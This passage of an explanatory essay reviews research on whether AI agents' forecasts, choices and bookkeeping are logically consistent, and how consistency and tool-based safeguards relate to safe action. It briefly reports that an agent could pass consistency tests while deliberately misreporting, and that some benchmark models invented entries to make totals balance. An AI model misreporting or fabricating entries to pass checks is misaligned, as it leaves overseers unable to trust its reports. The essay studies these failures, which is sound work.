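*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses an election to explain why. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this change improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right. The numbers alone aren't enough to tell which forecast to change,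 but the reasoning behind them might be.

The researchers therefore trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. GPT-5.1 made the original forecasts with access to web search. The table shows how several kinds of repair changed those forecasts, with negative numbers indicating improvements.

| Repair | Brier score | Violations of "can't be likelier than what it implies" |
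|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two repairs removed every violation of this rule, but one improved forecast accuracy only slightly and the other reduced it. The trained model left some violations but improved accuracy the most. Most of that gain disappeared when the model didn't have access to the reasoning.

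### Do strong forecasters still fail?

*The best forecasters agree with themselves*, by the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that the best agents rarely fail simple checks. FutureSearch instead looks for forecasts that obey the rules of probability but don't make sense together. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. This breaks no rule, but it implies that if Russia does invade another European country, there is about an 88% chance that it invades Austria.

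FutureSearch measured such problems in nine agents that research each forecasting question on a stored copy of the web. A language model reviewed each agent's forecasts together and revised those that conflicted. The score is the number of percentage points the forecasts moved, averaged over all questions. It was 0.96 for an agent built on Claude Opus 5, the most accurate of the nine, and 2.04 for one built on Claude Sonnet 5, the least accurate. Across all nine, agents with lower scores tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.85). The revisions improved every agent's accuracy, though the gain was statistically significant for only four.

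This correlation is weaker evidence of a link between consistency and accuracy than it looks, because the reviewing model's corrections depend on its own knowledge of the world. If that knowledge implies that an invasion of Austria is very unlikely, the model will correct the 7% forecast because it is too high, as well as because it fits badly with the 8% forecast. The score may therefore partly measure accuracy, as judged by a second forecaster.

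The claim that strong agents rarely fail simple checks also conflicts with what Yuan and colleagues found. Before any repair, the sum of GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points (a root mean square, which gives large misses more weight). Faulty questions are unlikely to explain this, since the researchers found no errors in the 50 negations they checked by hand. FutureSearch's agents are mostly newer and research each question for several minutes, which may account for the difference, but FutureSearch doesn't publish their failure rate on simple checks. Its claim also covers only "outright" failures. A contradiction of a fifth of a percentage point, like GPT-OSS-120B's average, is measurable but would rarely affect a decision.

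Good calibration doesn't remove contradictions either. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, introduces a benchmark called CoherenceBench. The models tested were less confident on the logically easier question 31% of the time, and common methods for improving calibration did not change this. Training that directly penalised Dutch books worked better.

### Whether choices fit stated probabilities

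An agent can give coherent probabilities and then ignore them when it acts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, without assuming anything about the agent's preferences. They ask for a probability in one session and a decision in another, and check two conditions.

First, the stated probability must reflect everything the agent's choice reveals about the outcome. Suppose the lamp shop's agent says on each of 100 mornings that there is a 30% chance the hotel will pay late. It orders lamps on 50 of those mornings and holds back on the other 50. The hotel pays late after five of the mornings when the agent ordered and 25 of the mornings when it held back. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since the hotel paid late 30 times in 100. But late payment was much less common after the mornings when the agent ordered, so its choices used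 information that was missing from its forecasts.

The second condition is that how often the agent makes a choice must move in only one direction as the probability rises. If the agent orders on 80% of mornings when it puts the risk at 10%, on 40% when it puts the risk at 30%, and on 70% when it puts the risk at 50%, no fixed set of goals can explain its behaviour.

The researchers used four medical tasks in which a model could diagnose a condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, but the stronger models failed by small margins. Using the model's decision along with its stated probability to predict the patient's condition, instead of the probability alone, reduced the error by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for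 Llama. The second condition clearly held in nine combinations and clearly failed in one.

An agent that passes both conditions behaves like some roughly rational decision maker who believes the probabilities it reports, but this doesn't prove that those probabilities guide its choices. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting. They also found that models whose choices fitted their probabilities didn't always have probabilities that were consistent with one another, so a tester needs to check both.

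An agent's choices can also be consistent with its probability estimates when those estimates are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose jobs that each model had a 50% chance of being able to do. Before each job, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. Every model's decisions were roughly rational given its estimates, but the estimates were too high, so models accepted jobs they should have declined.

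Some models, including several Claude Sonnet models, learned from their failures, accepted fewer jobs and earned more. Others, such as GPT-4.1, hardly changed. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they had to answer without reasoning, so current agents may do better.

### Choices from a budget

Choices can contradict one another even when no probabilities are involved. Suppose an agent has $200 a week to spend on lamps and shades, and its goals don't change.

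| | Price of a lamp | Price of a shade | Agent buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $20 | $10 | 8 lamps, 4 shades | $160 |
| Week 2 | $10 | $20 | 4 lamps, 8 shades | $160 |

In each week the agent could have bought the other week's basket and had $40 left over. Its choice in week 1 therefore implies that it prefers the first basket, and its choice in week 2 implies that it prefers the second. Each purchase is within the budget and the arithmetic is right, but no ranking of the two baskets fits both choices, assuming the agent would rather have more goods than fewer.

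*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing AI systems for such contradictions with a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. Under the rule it uses, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, an agent whose choices show that it prefers basket A to basket B, directly or through a chain of other baskets, must never choose B when A costs less. By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of choices obeys this rule if and only if some fixed ranking of baskets makes every choice the best one the agent could afford. As with de Finetti's theorem, if the choices pass, no other test of the same choices could find a contradiction.

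An index measures the size of a violation by how far the budgets must shrink for the contradiction to disappear. The index is 1 for consistent choices. In the example it is 0.8, because each week's rejected basket cost 80% of the budget.

Andrews proposes these tests but doesn't run them. The main evidence Andrews cites is a 2023 study by Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong, in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average, higher than people in comparable experiments. Each task involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which gives fewer opportunities for contradictions than a real purchasing job. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model and its version, and the subject.

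The test could easily give a false alarm in a real shop. If the hotel orders eight shades in week 2, buying more shades is sensible even though they have become more expensive. The test requires that the agent's goals stay the same, so the tester has to keep everything except prices and budgets fixed, or ask about hypothetical purchases.

### Forecasts about the agent's own actions

Most of the forecasts in these tests concern events that the model can't influence, such as stock returns, elections and a patient's illness. Programming tasks are an exception because the model's own work determines the outcome. Agents can remain overconfident about such work even after they have more information. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through long programming tasks, and *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that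 agents were less well calibrated after a solution was available than before work began.

For an agent that acts, the simplest check is whether its average forecast matches its probabilities and amounts. Suppose the lamp shop's agent is about to place the $300 order on day 10. It expects $150 in cash on day 30 if the hotel pays in time and −$100 if it doesn't, and gives the hotel a 60% chance of paying in time. Its average forecast must then be 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × (−100), or $50. If its budget assumes an average of $120, the residual is $70, and the agent is planning with money it doesn't expect to have, even if both possible balances are right.

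A tester should ask for these probabilities separately for each action, as in "if you place this order, how likely is the shop to miss its rent?" Asking how likely the agent is to place the order is less useful, because the agent decides that itself and can make almost any answer come true.

The rules of probability constrain an agent's forecasts for each action, but not how its forecasts for two different actions should compare. An agent may reasonably predict a lower risk of missing the rent if it places a larger order, for instance because the extra lamps are for a customer who pays in advance. A tester who assumes that spending more always increases the risk would wrongly flag that forecast.

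When an agent chooses between actions, coherence checks can test its forecasts for the option it rejects, while accuracy checks cannot. If the agent places an order, nobody will observe what would have happened without it, so no record can show whether the agent's forecast for not ordering was accurate. The tester can still check whether the probabilities the agent gave for that option are consistent with one another.

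## Whether consistency is evidence of understanding

A tester who finds a residual outside the tolerance can conclude that some prediction is wrong. But the residual alone, even if it is zero, isn't enough to establish whether the agent understands what its action does. Here, understanding an action's consequences means being able to work out what the action changes and by how much, in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones. This doesn't require the agent to be conscious.

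### The argument from failure

The negative argument has three premises:

1. Understanding an action's consequences includes grasping the constraints on what it changes.
2. Whoever grasps a constraint respects it when suitably asked.
3. This agent was suitably asked and didn't respect the constraint.

If all three are true, the agent doesn't grasp the constraint and lacks at least that part of the understanding.

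The premise that understanding includes grasping constraints is most convincing for constraints the agent needs to make its predictions. In the lamp shop, someone who expects to buy $600 of lamps and still have the $600 hasn't understood buying. But people cooked with fire for thousands of years before chemists established that burning conserves mass, and many of them surely understood what adding another log would do.

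Testers can also wrongly conclude that the agent broke a constraint. Daniel Dragonevskiy had to discard the whole first run of the experiments for *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, which asked models questions in Russian and English. One answer was labelled with a Cyrillic letter that was also the first piece of the Russian word for "true". The software read only that first piece, so it recorded some answers as their opposites.

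The dispute is mostly about whether anyone who understands a constraint will respect it when asked. In the accounting tests, o3-mini subtracted correctly and then copied the result with one wrong digit, which is weak evidence that it doesn't understand subtraction. Wording also affects the answers, since a remark about a phone battery shifted GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts. A tester can still maintain that understanding leads to consistency by saying that these questions weren't "suitable", but if testers can say that after any failure, no failure can count against an agent. They should therefore decide beforehand which wordings, tools and number of attempts are suitable.

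### Educated people who fail

People also fail simple tests of stocks and flows. Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub dynamics*, gave MIT graduate students a graph of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to sketch the amount of water in the tub over time. Only 36% got it right, although the flows changed in straight lines.

In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) showed 173 graduate students, all of whom had taken calculus, a graph of the people entering and leaving a department store each minute for half an hour. Almost all the students found the minute when most people entered (96%) and the minute when most people left (95%). But only 44% found the minute when the store was fullest, and 31% the minute when it was emptiest. Finding the fullest minute takes no calculation. The store fills up as long as more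 people enter than leave, so it's fullest where the two lines cross. When asked for that minute, 29% of the students chose the one when the net inflow was greatest.

The researchers then changed one possible cause at a time, using several groups of students:

| Suspected cause | Change to the test | Fullest minute right, before and after | Emptiest minute right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
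| Too much data | 12 minutes instead of 30 | 44% → 52% | 31% → 41% |
| Trouble with graphs | table or text instead of a graph | 61% → 51% | 48% → 44% |
| Unfamiliar setting | a bathtub or two cars instead of a store | 22% → 31% | 17% → 31% |
| Lack of effort | students may leave early if they're right | 19% → 16% | 22% → 13% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The last two comparisons had only 18 to 37 students in each group, so they could have missed a moderate effect, but no change came close to solving the problem.

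In the simplest version, ten people enter an empty store every minute and five leave. 18 of 37 undergraduates answered incorrectly when asked how many people were inside after each minute. Most of them wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. A consistency check on those answers would give a residual of −5 in every minute after the first.

Cronin and colleagues conclude that many of the students don't understand accumulation, even though they can presumably run a bath without flooding it. The pattern of errors supports this over the alternative, that the students understand accumulation but still fail a test of it. When 282 students drew the number of people in the store over time, 71% of the wrong drawings had exactly the same shape as the inflow or net flow, whereas careless slips would have produced many different shapes.

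The students manage their baths because they can watch the water and turn off the tap. An agent that checks its balance after every payment may manage its money in the same way. Such feedback helps less when it arrives late. Cronin and colleagues point out that the amount of greenhouse gas in the air keeps rising as long as emissions exceed what nature removes, yet most adults think it follows the same pattern as emissions.

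### Separating the causes of an agent's failure

Testers can change one thing at a time for AI agents too:

| Change to the test | Likely cause if the failure disappears |
|---|---|
| Software does the arithmetic | a slip in calculation |
| The agent answers many times and the tester keeps the most common answer | chance |
| The tester asks the same question in other words | a misreading |
| The prompt states the rules | not knowing or not applying them |

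The accounting benchmark FinBalance includes something close to the first test, because its software adds up the model's own entries. DeepSeek Chat usually reported a wrong balance sheet even when its entries implied the right one, which suggests that much of its failure was in adding up and reporting. For about half of the records, though, the balance sheet was still wrong when the software did the addition.

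Chance accounted for only a small share of the strong contradictions that Fluri and colleagues found. In ScratchWorld, models did much better when they were given the rules, but even the best model performed far worse than the program that executes those rules.

Whether an agent's need to be told a rule shows poor understanding depends on the rule. Nobody could guess a company's hidden policy on laptops, so failing without it is no evidence of poor understanding. But an agent that has to be told that money it has spent is gone has a gap in its understanding, and its users won't think to remind it. Failure is strongest as evidence of poor understanding when it persists through all four changes and the errors follow a pattern, as they did in the students' drawings.

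### Must next-word predictors contradict themselves?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the way language models generate text makes such failures unavoidable. A model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software around it then picks the most probable word or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

Goldstein's example works for the lamp shop. Suppose we ask a model, in separate sessions, how likely the hotel is to pay its bill this week, next week, and in either of the two weeks. The model is torn between three views:

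| View | Probability of answering with this view | This week | Next week | Either week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

For each single week, the most probable answer comes from view 1. For the two weeks together, views 2 and 3 agree on 30%, and their combined probability of 0.6 exceeds view 1's 0.4. So the model gives 30%, 40% and 30%, although the first two should add up to the third. If each ticket pays $100 when its event happens, a bettor can sell the model the first two tickets for $70, buy the third from it for $30, and keep $40 whatever the hotel does. Drawing answers at random makes the inconsistency worse, because the model can then give different answers to the same question.

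A person undecided between the same views would average them and say 21%, 25% and 46%, which is consistent. Finding the most probable sentence about a probability is a different task from estimating the probability. Goldstein shows that choices have the same problem. A model can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a trader can then take it through that cycle repeatedly, charging a small fee for each swap.

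Goldstein accepts that the argument doesn't apply within a single conversation, where the model can fit each answer to its earlier ones. This matches what happened when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 of their stock questions in one prompt. One objection to the argument is that the model might have coherent internal probabilities that its answers don't reveal. Goldstein replies that these wouldn't be beliefs, because they don't combine with desires to produce coherent choices.

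Goldstein has found a way in which next-word predictors can contradict themselves, but hasn't shown that they must, because the argument assumes that the model is still undecided when it writes its answer. If the model first works out the average and then writes "46%", nearly all of the probability is on that answer, and picking the most probable one does no harm. Goldstein replies that training discourages extreme predictions and that human text about likelihoods varies as much as any other text. This may be right for a model trained only to imitate text, but developers now also train models by rewarding good answers, which can push them towards a single answer. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, nearly always repeated its forecast when asked again.

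The argument also doesn't establish how large the contradictions will be. The $40 in the example is about 13 cents per dollar staked. A bettor could guarantee a profit of about a fifth of a cent per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B's real forecasts.

### The argument from success

The positive argument is an inference to the best explanation. The agent's predictions satisfy a constraint in many cases, the best explanation is that it grasps the constraint, and so it probably does. This fails whenever something else explains the zero residuals equally well, and the tests in earlier sections provide several examples:

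- A predictor that copies the present state never creates money, because it never changes anything.
- Grok-4.3 often reported balance sheets that agreed with its entries, but it had left out more than half of the entries.
- A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.
- A spreadsheet that calculates equity as assets minus liabilities will balance whatever anybody types into it.

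How much a pass should count as evidence of understanding depends on how often a system without that understanding would also pass. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that an agent that grasps a constraint passes a test 95% of the time, and one that doesn't passes 60% of the time because it can get the last number by subtraction. If we start with a 50% probability that the agent grasps the constraint, a pass raises it only to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%. If a better test cuts the pass rate for agents that don't grasp the constraint to 5%, a pass raises the probability to 95%.

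### Consistency that a tool supplies

Suppose an agent keeps the lamp shop's books in software that rejects unbalanced entries. The books will always balance, whether or not the agent understands double-entry bookkeeping.

The case for judging the model alone is that the consistency disappears without the tool, since no software will reject a balance that the same model estimates in an email. The tool also guarantees very little, because it will accept a $600 payment recorded in the wrong account or recorded twice. The model still has to identify what happened correctly.

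The case for judging the whole system, including its tools, is that we judge people this way. Few accountants could close a company's books without a spreadsheet, and we don't conclude from this that they don't understand accounting. The shop's owner also relies on the books the system produces, not on what the model could do alone. Testing the model without the tool would make the agent look less reliable than it is.

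To find out whether the shop's books will balance next month, we should test the system with the tools it will have. To find out how the agent will handle a case that the tools don't cover, we have to test what the model contributes. One way is to introduce an error into a tool. If the ledger silently drops the delivery charge from every order, an agent that understands its purchases should notice that the ledger shows more cash than it expected, while an agent that merely passes on the ledger's figures won't.

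Goldstein raises a similar question about conversations. If a model is consistent only because its earlier answers are in its context, the consistency may be a property of the conversation rather than of the model, and it ends when the conversation ends.

### Defining degrees of understanding

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proposes to define understanding by consistency. The idea comes from the theory that a word's meaning lies in the inferences it permits. For example, someone who understands "higher than" sees that if one mountain is higher than a second, the second isn't higher than the first. On this definition, a model understands a set of words to degree (*k*, *ε*) if no bettor who combines at most *k* related statements can guarantee a profit above *ε* per dollar staked against it. With *k* = 2, the bettor can use a statement and its negation, or one question asked in two formats.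 With *k* = 3, the bettor can also use chains such as "A is higher than B, B is higher than C, so A is higher than C".

Understanding comes in degrees here because no real agent, human or machine, can be expected to avoid every contradiction in a large set of probabilities. Checking for them all can take an impractical amount of computation.

The definition also gives a score for each word. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had a median guaranteed loss of 0.000 on statements about capital cities, 0.428 on the heights of mountains and 0.482 on the lengths of rivers. The worst possible score with two statements is 0.5, which a model gets by assigning probability 1 to both a statement and its negation. Dragonevskiy concludes that the model understands "capital of" but not "higher than".

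Dragonevskiy blames some of these contradictions on training. Suppose half of the training text comes from authors who assert a claim and half from authors who deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 70% when the question is in one style and 30% when it's in the other. Both probabilities predict the text well, because style is evidence about who is writing. But a user's choice of Russian or English isn't evidence about the height of a mountain, and a bettor can profit from such a gap by buying at 30 and selling at 70. More text of the same kind won't fix this, because training never compares the two answers.

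Unlike Goldstein, Dragonevskiy thinks training can fix the problem, and tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B. He trained the model on facts and added a penalty equal to the bettor's guaranteed profit. Contradictions between a statement and its negation nearly vanished, and those between formats fell by more than half on average, but two of the four runs failed. In some failed cases the model gave everything a probability of 50%, which is coherent, and in others it gave extreme answers that were also coherent but had little to do with the truth.

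A second version therefore added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities. The table gives the bettor's guaranteed profit per dollar staked:

| Training | Statement and its negation | Same question in two formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and accuracy penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, accuracy penalty and betting penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The betting penalty caused the drop in contradictions between formats. It didn't lower accuracy, since the model got 84.8% of new facts right with the penalty and 83.2% after training on facts only. Eight of the ten runs were stable. The effect also held for statements the model hadn't seen and, in a second model, for a new way of phrasing negation.

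The most important result for the argument from success is that part of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's apparent coherence was just extreme confidence. Its median guaranteed loss across all the main tests together was only 0.0001, which looks like near-perfect understanding, but Dragonevskiy found that it gave probabilities close to 0% or 100% on most items. A model that gives a probability of 100% to a statement and 0% to its negation is coherent whether or not the statement is true. SmolLM3-3B, by contrast, was much more confident about real things than about invented ones, as it should be.

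This result is a problem for the definition. Qwen2.5-3B, which was also extremely confident, had a median loss of 0.000 on mountains and rivers, so by the definition it understands "higher than" better than the 7-billion-parameter model. Dragonevskiy accepts that a coherent believer in a flat earth would pass and that the definition covers only the ability to make inferences, which is one part of understanding. The definition also doesn't yet cover actions, because none of the statements describe what an action would change.

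### Orbits without gravity

A model can also make accurate predictions without having learned the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Orbits that accurate nearly conserve energy, so the model would probably have passed a conservation check too.

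Newton explained such orbits with a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. To find out whether the model had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, then used software to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas. All were wrong, and three didn't include the distance. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law all five times.

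The software always returns some formula, so the strange formulas show only that the predictions followed no simple law, not that the model had five theories of gravity. The test also seems fair, because the researchers gave the model two true forces from each test system, which is enough to fix the scale. After that, the force varies only with distance. The model therefore didn't need to know the planet's mass, which it couldn't have worked out from the orbit because mass hardly affects a planet's path.

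They found something similar in the board game Othello, where a model trained to reconstruct the board from a list of moves often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. It had learned just enough about the board to do what its training rewarded. An agent could likewise learn just enough about a shop to make the totals agree.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so the models first had to infer what they were predicting. All three models are also now more than a year old.

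*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the transformer's design. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training its representations of neighbouring positions were unrelated. Even after training, it had only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it couldn't work out the force. Liu and colleagues gave their model the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make it more robust. It then learned to fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions, as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as Newton did.

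Transformers can learn the law of gravity. But a model that continues an ellipse and a model that calculates forces can both predict orbits well, so we can't tell from accuracy on orbits alone which one we have. The difference would matter if a second star came close, because the planet's path would no longer be an ellipse.

### What stronger evidence would look like

A test is better evidence of understanding if an agent is unlikely to pass it without grasping the constraint. One approach is to use constraints that the agent can't have read about. Suppose a made-up game has a machine that turns two blue tokens into three red ones. Then 3 × blue + 2 × red never changes, though this isn't written in the rules. A player who starts with 10 blue and 4 red tokens has a total of 38. After three uses of the machine, the player has 4 blue and 13 red, and the total is still 38. If the agent predicts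 4 and 12, the total is 36, so the residual is −2. The tester can also ask whether the player could ever hold 4 blue and 14 red. An agent that has grasped the constraint can say no without playing, because the total would be 40.

Another approach is to intervene, by changing one fact and checking that the right predictions change by the right amounts. The lamp shop starts with $1,000 and 10 lamps and orders 40 more:

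| Change | Cash | Lamps | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($15 a lamp, paid at once) | $400 | 50 | $0 |
| The price is $16 | $360 | 50 | $0 |
| Payment is due next month | $1,000 | 50 | $600 |
| Five lamps arrive broken and the supplier refunds them | $475 | 45 | $0 |

An agent that copies the starting state fails in every row, and one that repeats the answer to the original question fails in every row but the first. The agent also has to keep the numbers that shouldn't change, such as the number of lamps when the price rises.

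Finally, the tester can withhold the totals. An agent that knows the total and all but one of the parts can get the last part by subtraction, and an agent that knows which difference must be zero can invent an entry to make it zero, as the models in AccountingBench did. The tester should ask for the cash, the lamps, the debt and each payment in separate sessions, without mentioning the total or the check, and add up the answers afterwards. If the numbers still agree after an unfamiliar change, copying, subtraction and invented entries can't easily explain the agreement.

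## What the checks can do for safe action

A wrong number in a forecast causes damage only when an agent acts on it. The damage depends on whether anyone can undo the action, how fast it takes effect and how soon real-world evidence reveals the error.

### From a wrong number to harm

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde mistakenly sent a stranger on social media tokens worth about $450,000. Its developer, Nik Pash (pashpashpash), explained the mistake in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The stranger had asked for about $320 in cryptocurrency. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of a token named after it, checked its wallet, found 52 million tokens and sent them all. Almost all of them had come from the token's creator, who had given the agent 5% of the total supply days earlier. The agent had lost its record of this gift. According to SolanaFloor, its previous session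 had crashed, and the new one started with its long-term notes but without its wallet balance or the origin of the tokens.

A check on resource limits would have allowed the transfer, because the wallet held 52 million tokens. The stock and flow equation would have exposed the error. If the wallet had been empty beforehand, a $300 purchase would have left about $300 in it, not 1,500 times as much. Nobody could cancel the payment. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists irreversible blockchain transactions among the risks of such wallets.

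The same month, people made a much larger mistake without any AI at Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. As HODLFM reports, someone had set the wrong unit in the payout system, so customers received rewards in bitcoin instead of won. The system credited them with about 620,000 bitcoin, worth some $44 billion, when the exchange held fewer than 43,000. This was possible because Bithumb changed only the balances in its internal ledger and didn't record each transaction on the blockchain, according to Asia Business Daily's *FSS Converts Probe into On-Site Investigation over Bithumb's Erroneous Bitcoin Payout Incident*. Comparing the payout with the exchange's holdings would have stopped it.

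That also made the mistake easier to undo. Bithumb restricted the 695 affected accounts within 35 minutes. It recovered 99.7% of the bitcoin the same day and replaced the 1,788 bitcoin that customers had already sold, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*. The error was almost 100,000 times the size of Lobstar Wilde's in dollars, but most of it was reversible.

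Suppose a lamp shop has five lamps left and two agents selling them, one on the website and one by email. Both see five in stock, and one promises four lamps while the other promises three. Each promise could be met alone, but together they exceed the stock by two, and nobody notices until someone packs the orders. Two agents that each book 600 kg onto a van with a 1,000 kg limit make the same mistake, with a greater risk of injury.

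Suppose an agent controls a pump that fills a 500-litre tank at 50 litres a minute. It estimates that the tank contains 380 litres, so it starts to add 100. The tank actually contains 420 litres and overflows after 96 seconds. Similarly, a robot that misjudges a cup's position by two centimetres may miss the cup or knock it over.

| Mistake | Can anyone undo it? | How soon it does harm | What exposes it |
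|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde's transfer | only if the recipient pays it back | at once | people who saw the transfer |
| Bithumb's payout | mostly | minutes, once customers sell | the exchange's own monitoring |
| Stock promised twice (hypothetical) | usually, with a refund or a new order | days | packing the orders |
| Overfilled tank (hypothetical) | not if the liquid is dangerous | 96 seconds | a level sensor or a wet floor |
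| Missed grasp (hypothetical) | usually, by trying again | about a second | the robot's camera |

Checking after the action may be good enough for the missed grasp and the double promise. The transfer needs a check beforehand, and the tank needs either a check beforehand or a sensor that can stop the pump.

### A forgotten fee

Suppose a company has $130,000 in its bank account and has promised a lender to keep at least $100,000 there. Its agent plans twelve payments of $2,500, a total of $30,000, and predicts a final balance of $100,000. But the agent has left out the bank's $400 fee on each payment, so the account will end at $95,200 and the company will have broken its promise.

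| After payment | Agent's balance | Bank's balance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $127,500 | $127,100 | $400 |
| 2 | $125,000 | $124,200 | $800 |
| 10 | $105,000 | $101,000 | $4,000 |
| 11 | $102,500 | $98,100 | $4,400 |
| 12 | $100,000 | $95,200 | $4,800 |

The agent's figures pass every internal check. Each balance equals the previous one minus $2,500, and the two sides of each entry are equal. Replaying the entries through software that does exact arithmetic gives $100,000 again, because the fee is missing from the entries too.

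Reconciliation with the bank's record does catch the error, but its value depends on when the agent does it. If the agent reconciles after the first payment, it can discover the fee from the $400 difference while the company can still afford nine more payments. By the twelfth payment, it would discover the error only after the company had broken its promise. And if the bank collects all its fees at the end of the month, even reconciling after every payment won't reveal them in time, so the agent would have to look up the bank's charges or last month's statement before it starts.

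The tolerance can also hide the fee. Suppose the company ignores differences of up to $500, and after each payment the agent adopts the bank's balance as its new starting point. The difference is $400 each time, so every check passes, even on the eleventh payment, when the account falls below $100,000. If the agent adds up the differences, the total is $800 after the second payment and the check fails. A tolerance should therefore apply to the accumulated difference as well as to each step.

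The plan was risky even before anyone knew about the fee, because it left no margin for error. If the agent's forecasts for similar months have missed by up to $5,000, the agent should plan to end with at least $105,000.

### Keeping the state in code

One safeguard is to have ordinary code track the balance instead of the language model. *Web World Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which code stores the state and calculates every change to it. The code handles details such as inventories, positions and resource limits, and can block spending that exceeds the balance. The language model supplies descriptions, dialogue and ideas.

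The code first computes the next state from the present state and the action, and the model then writes its text based on that new state. Even a bad description of a purchase therefore can't change how much money is left. When the model proposes something new, such as an item for a game, it must fill in a fixed form with fields like weight and cost, and the code rejects a proposal that doesn't fit the form.

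For the company's payments, this would work as follows:

1. The model proposes a payment, with an amount and a recipient.
2. The code subtracts the amount and any fee from the stored balance.
3. If the result is below $100,000, the code refuses.
4. Otherwise the code sends the payment and saves the new balance, and the model writes the email to the supplier.

Code that includes the fee makes ten payments and refuses the eleventh, but if the programmer forgot the fee, the code makes the same mistake as the agent twelve times.

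Feng and colleagues built demonstrations such as a travel atlas and a card game, but they didn't measure how often the design prevents errors. One demonstration, a sandbox game called AI Alchemy, shows that wrong rules can also come from the language model. When two materials meet for the first time, the code prompts the model for what should happen and stores the answer as a rule. The code limits some of the numbers in these rules, such as the probability of decay, but a rule within those limits can still be false, and the code will apply it to every later collision between those materials.

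*CASSANDRA* (2026) also has a language model write the rules, and divides them into three kinds of function. The first calculates the effects of an action. The second calculates changes that happen whatever the agent does, such as paying fixed salaries. An agent that calculates only the effects of its own actions can miss expenses such as these salaries or the lamp shop's rent. The third allows an action to run only if every relevant condition holds.

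Code also makes a missing rule easier to find. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models that work with text, points out that if a world model is written as code, people can inspect, replay and verify it independently of the language model. An accountant who reads the payment rule can see that it has no line for fees, but nobody can yet read a language model's weights that way.

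### Forcing predictions to conserve

When nobody knows the exact rules needed to compute a prediction with simple code, software can still force the prediction to satisfy the known constraints. *A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model* does this by projection, which replaces a predicted state with the closest state that satisfies all the constraints.

Suppose two tanks contain a total of 100 litres, and neither can hold more than 60. A model predicts that after a pump has run, they will contain 70 and 20 litres. The first figure exceeds the tank's capacity, and the total is 10 litres short. Capping each tank separately gives 60 and 20, which increases the shortfall to 20 litres. Projecting the prediction onto all the constraints at once gives 60 and 40.

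The researchers compared these methods on a small system whose constraints they knew exactly:

| Method | Largest remaining violation | Average size of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.0 | 0 |
| Each value capped separately | 2.0 | 1.75 |
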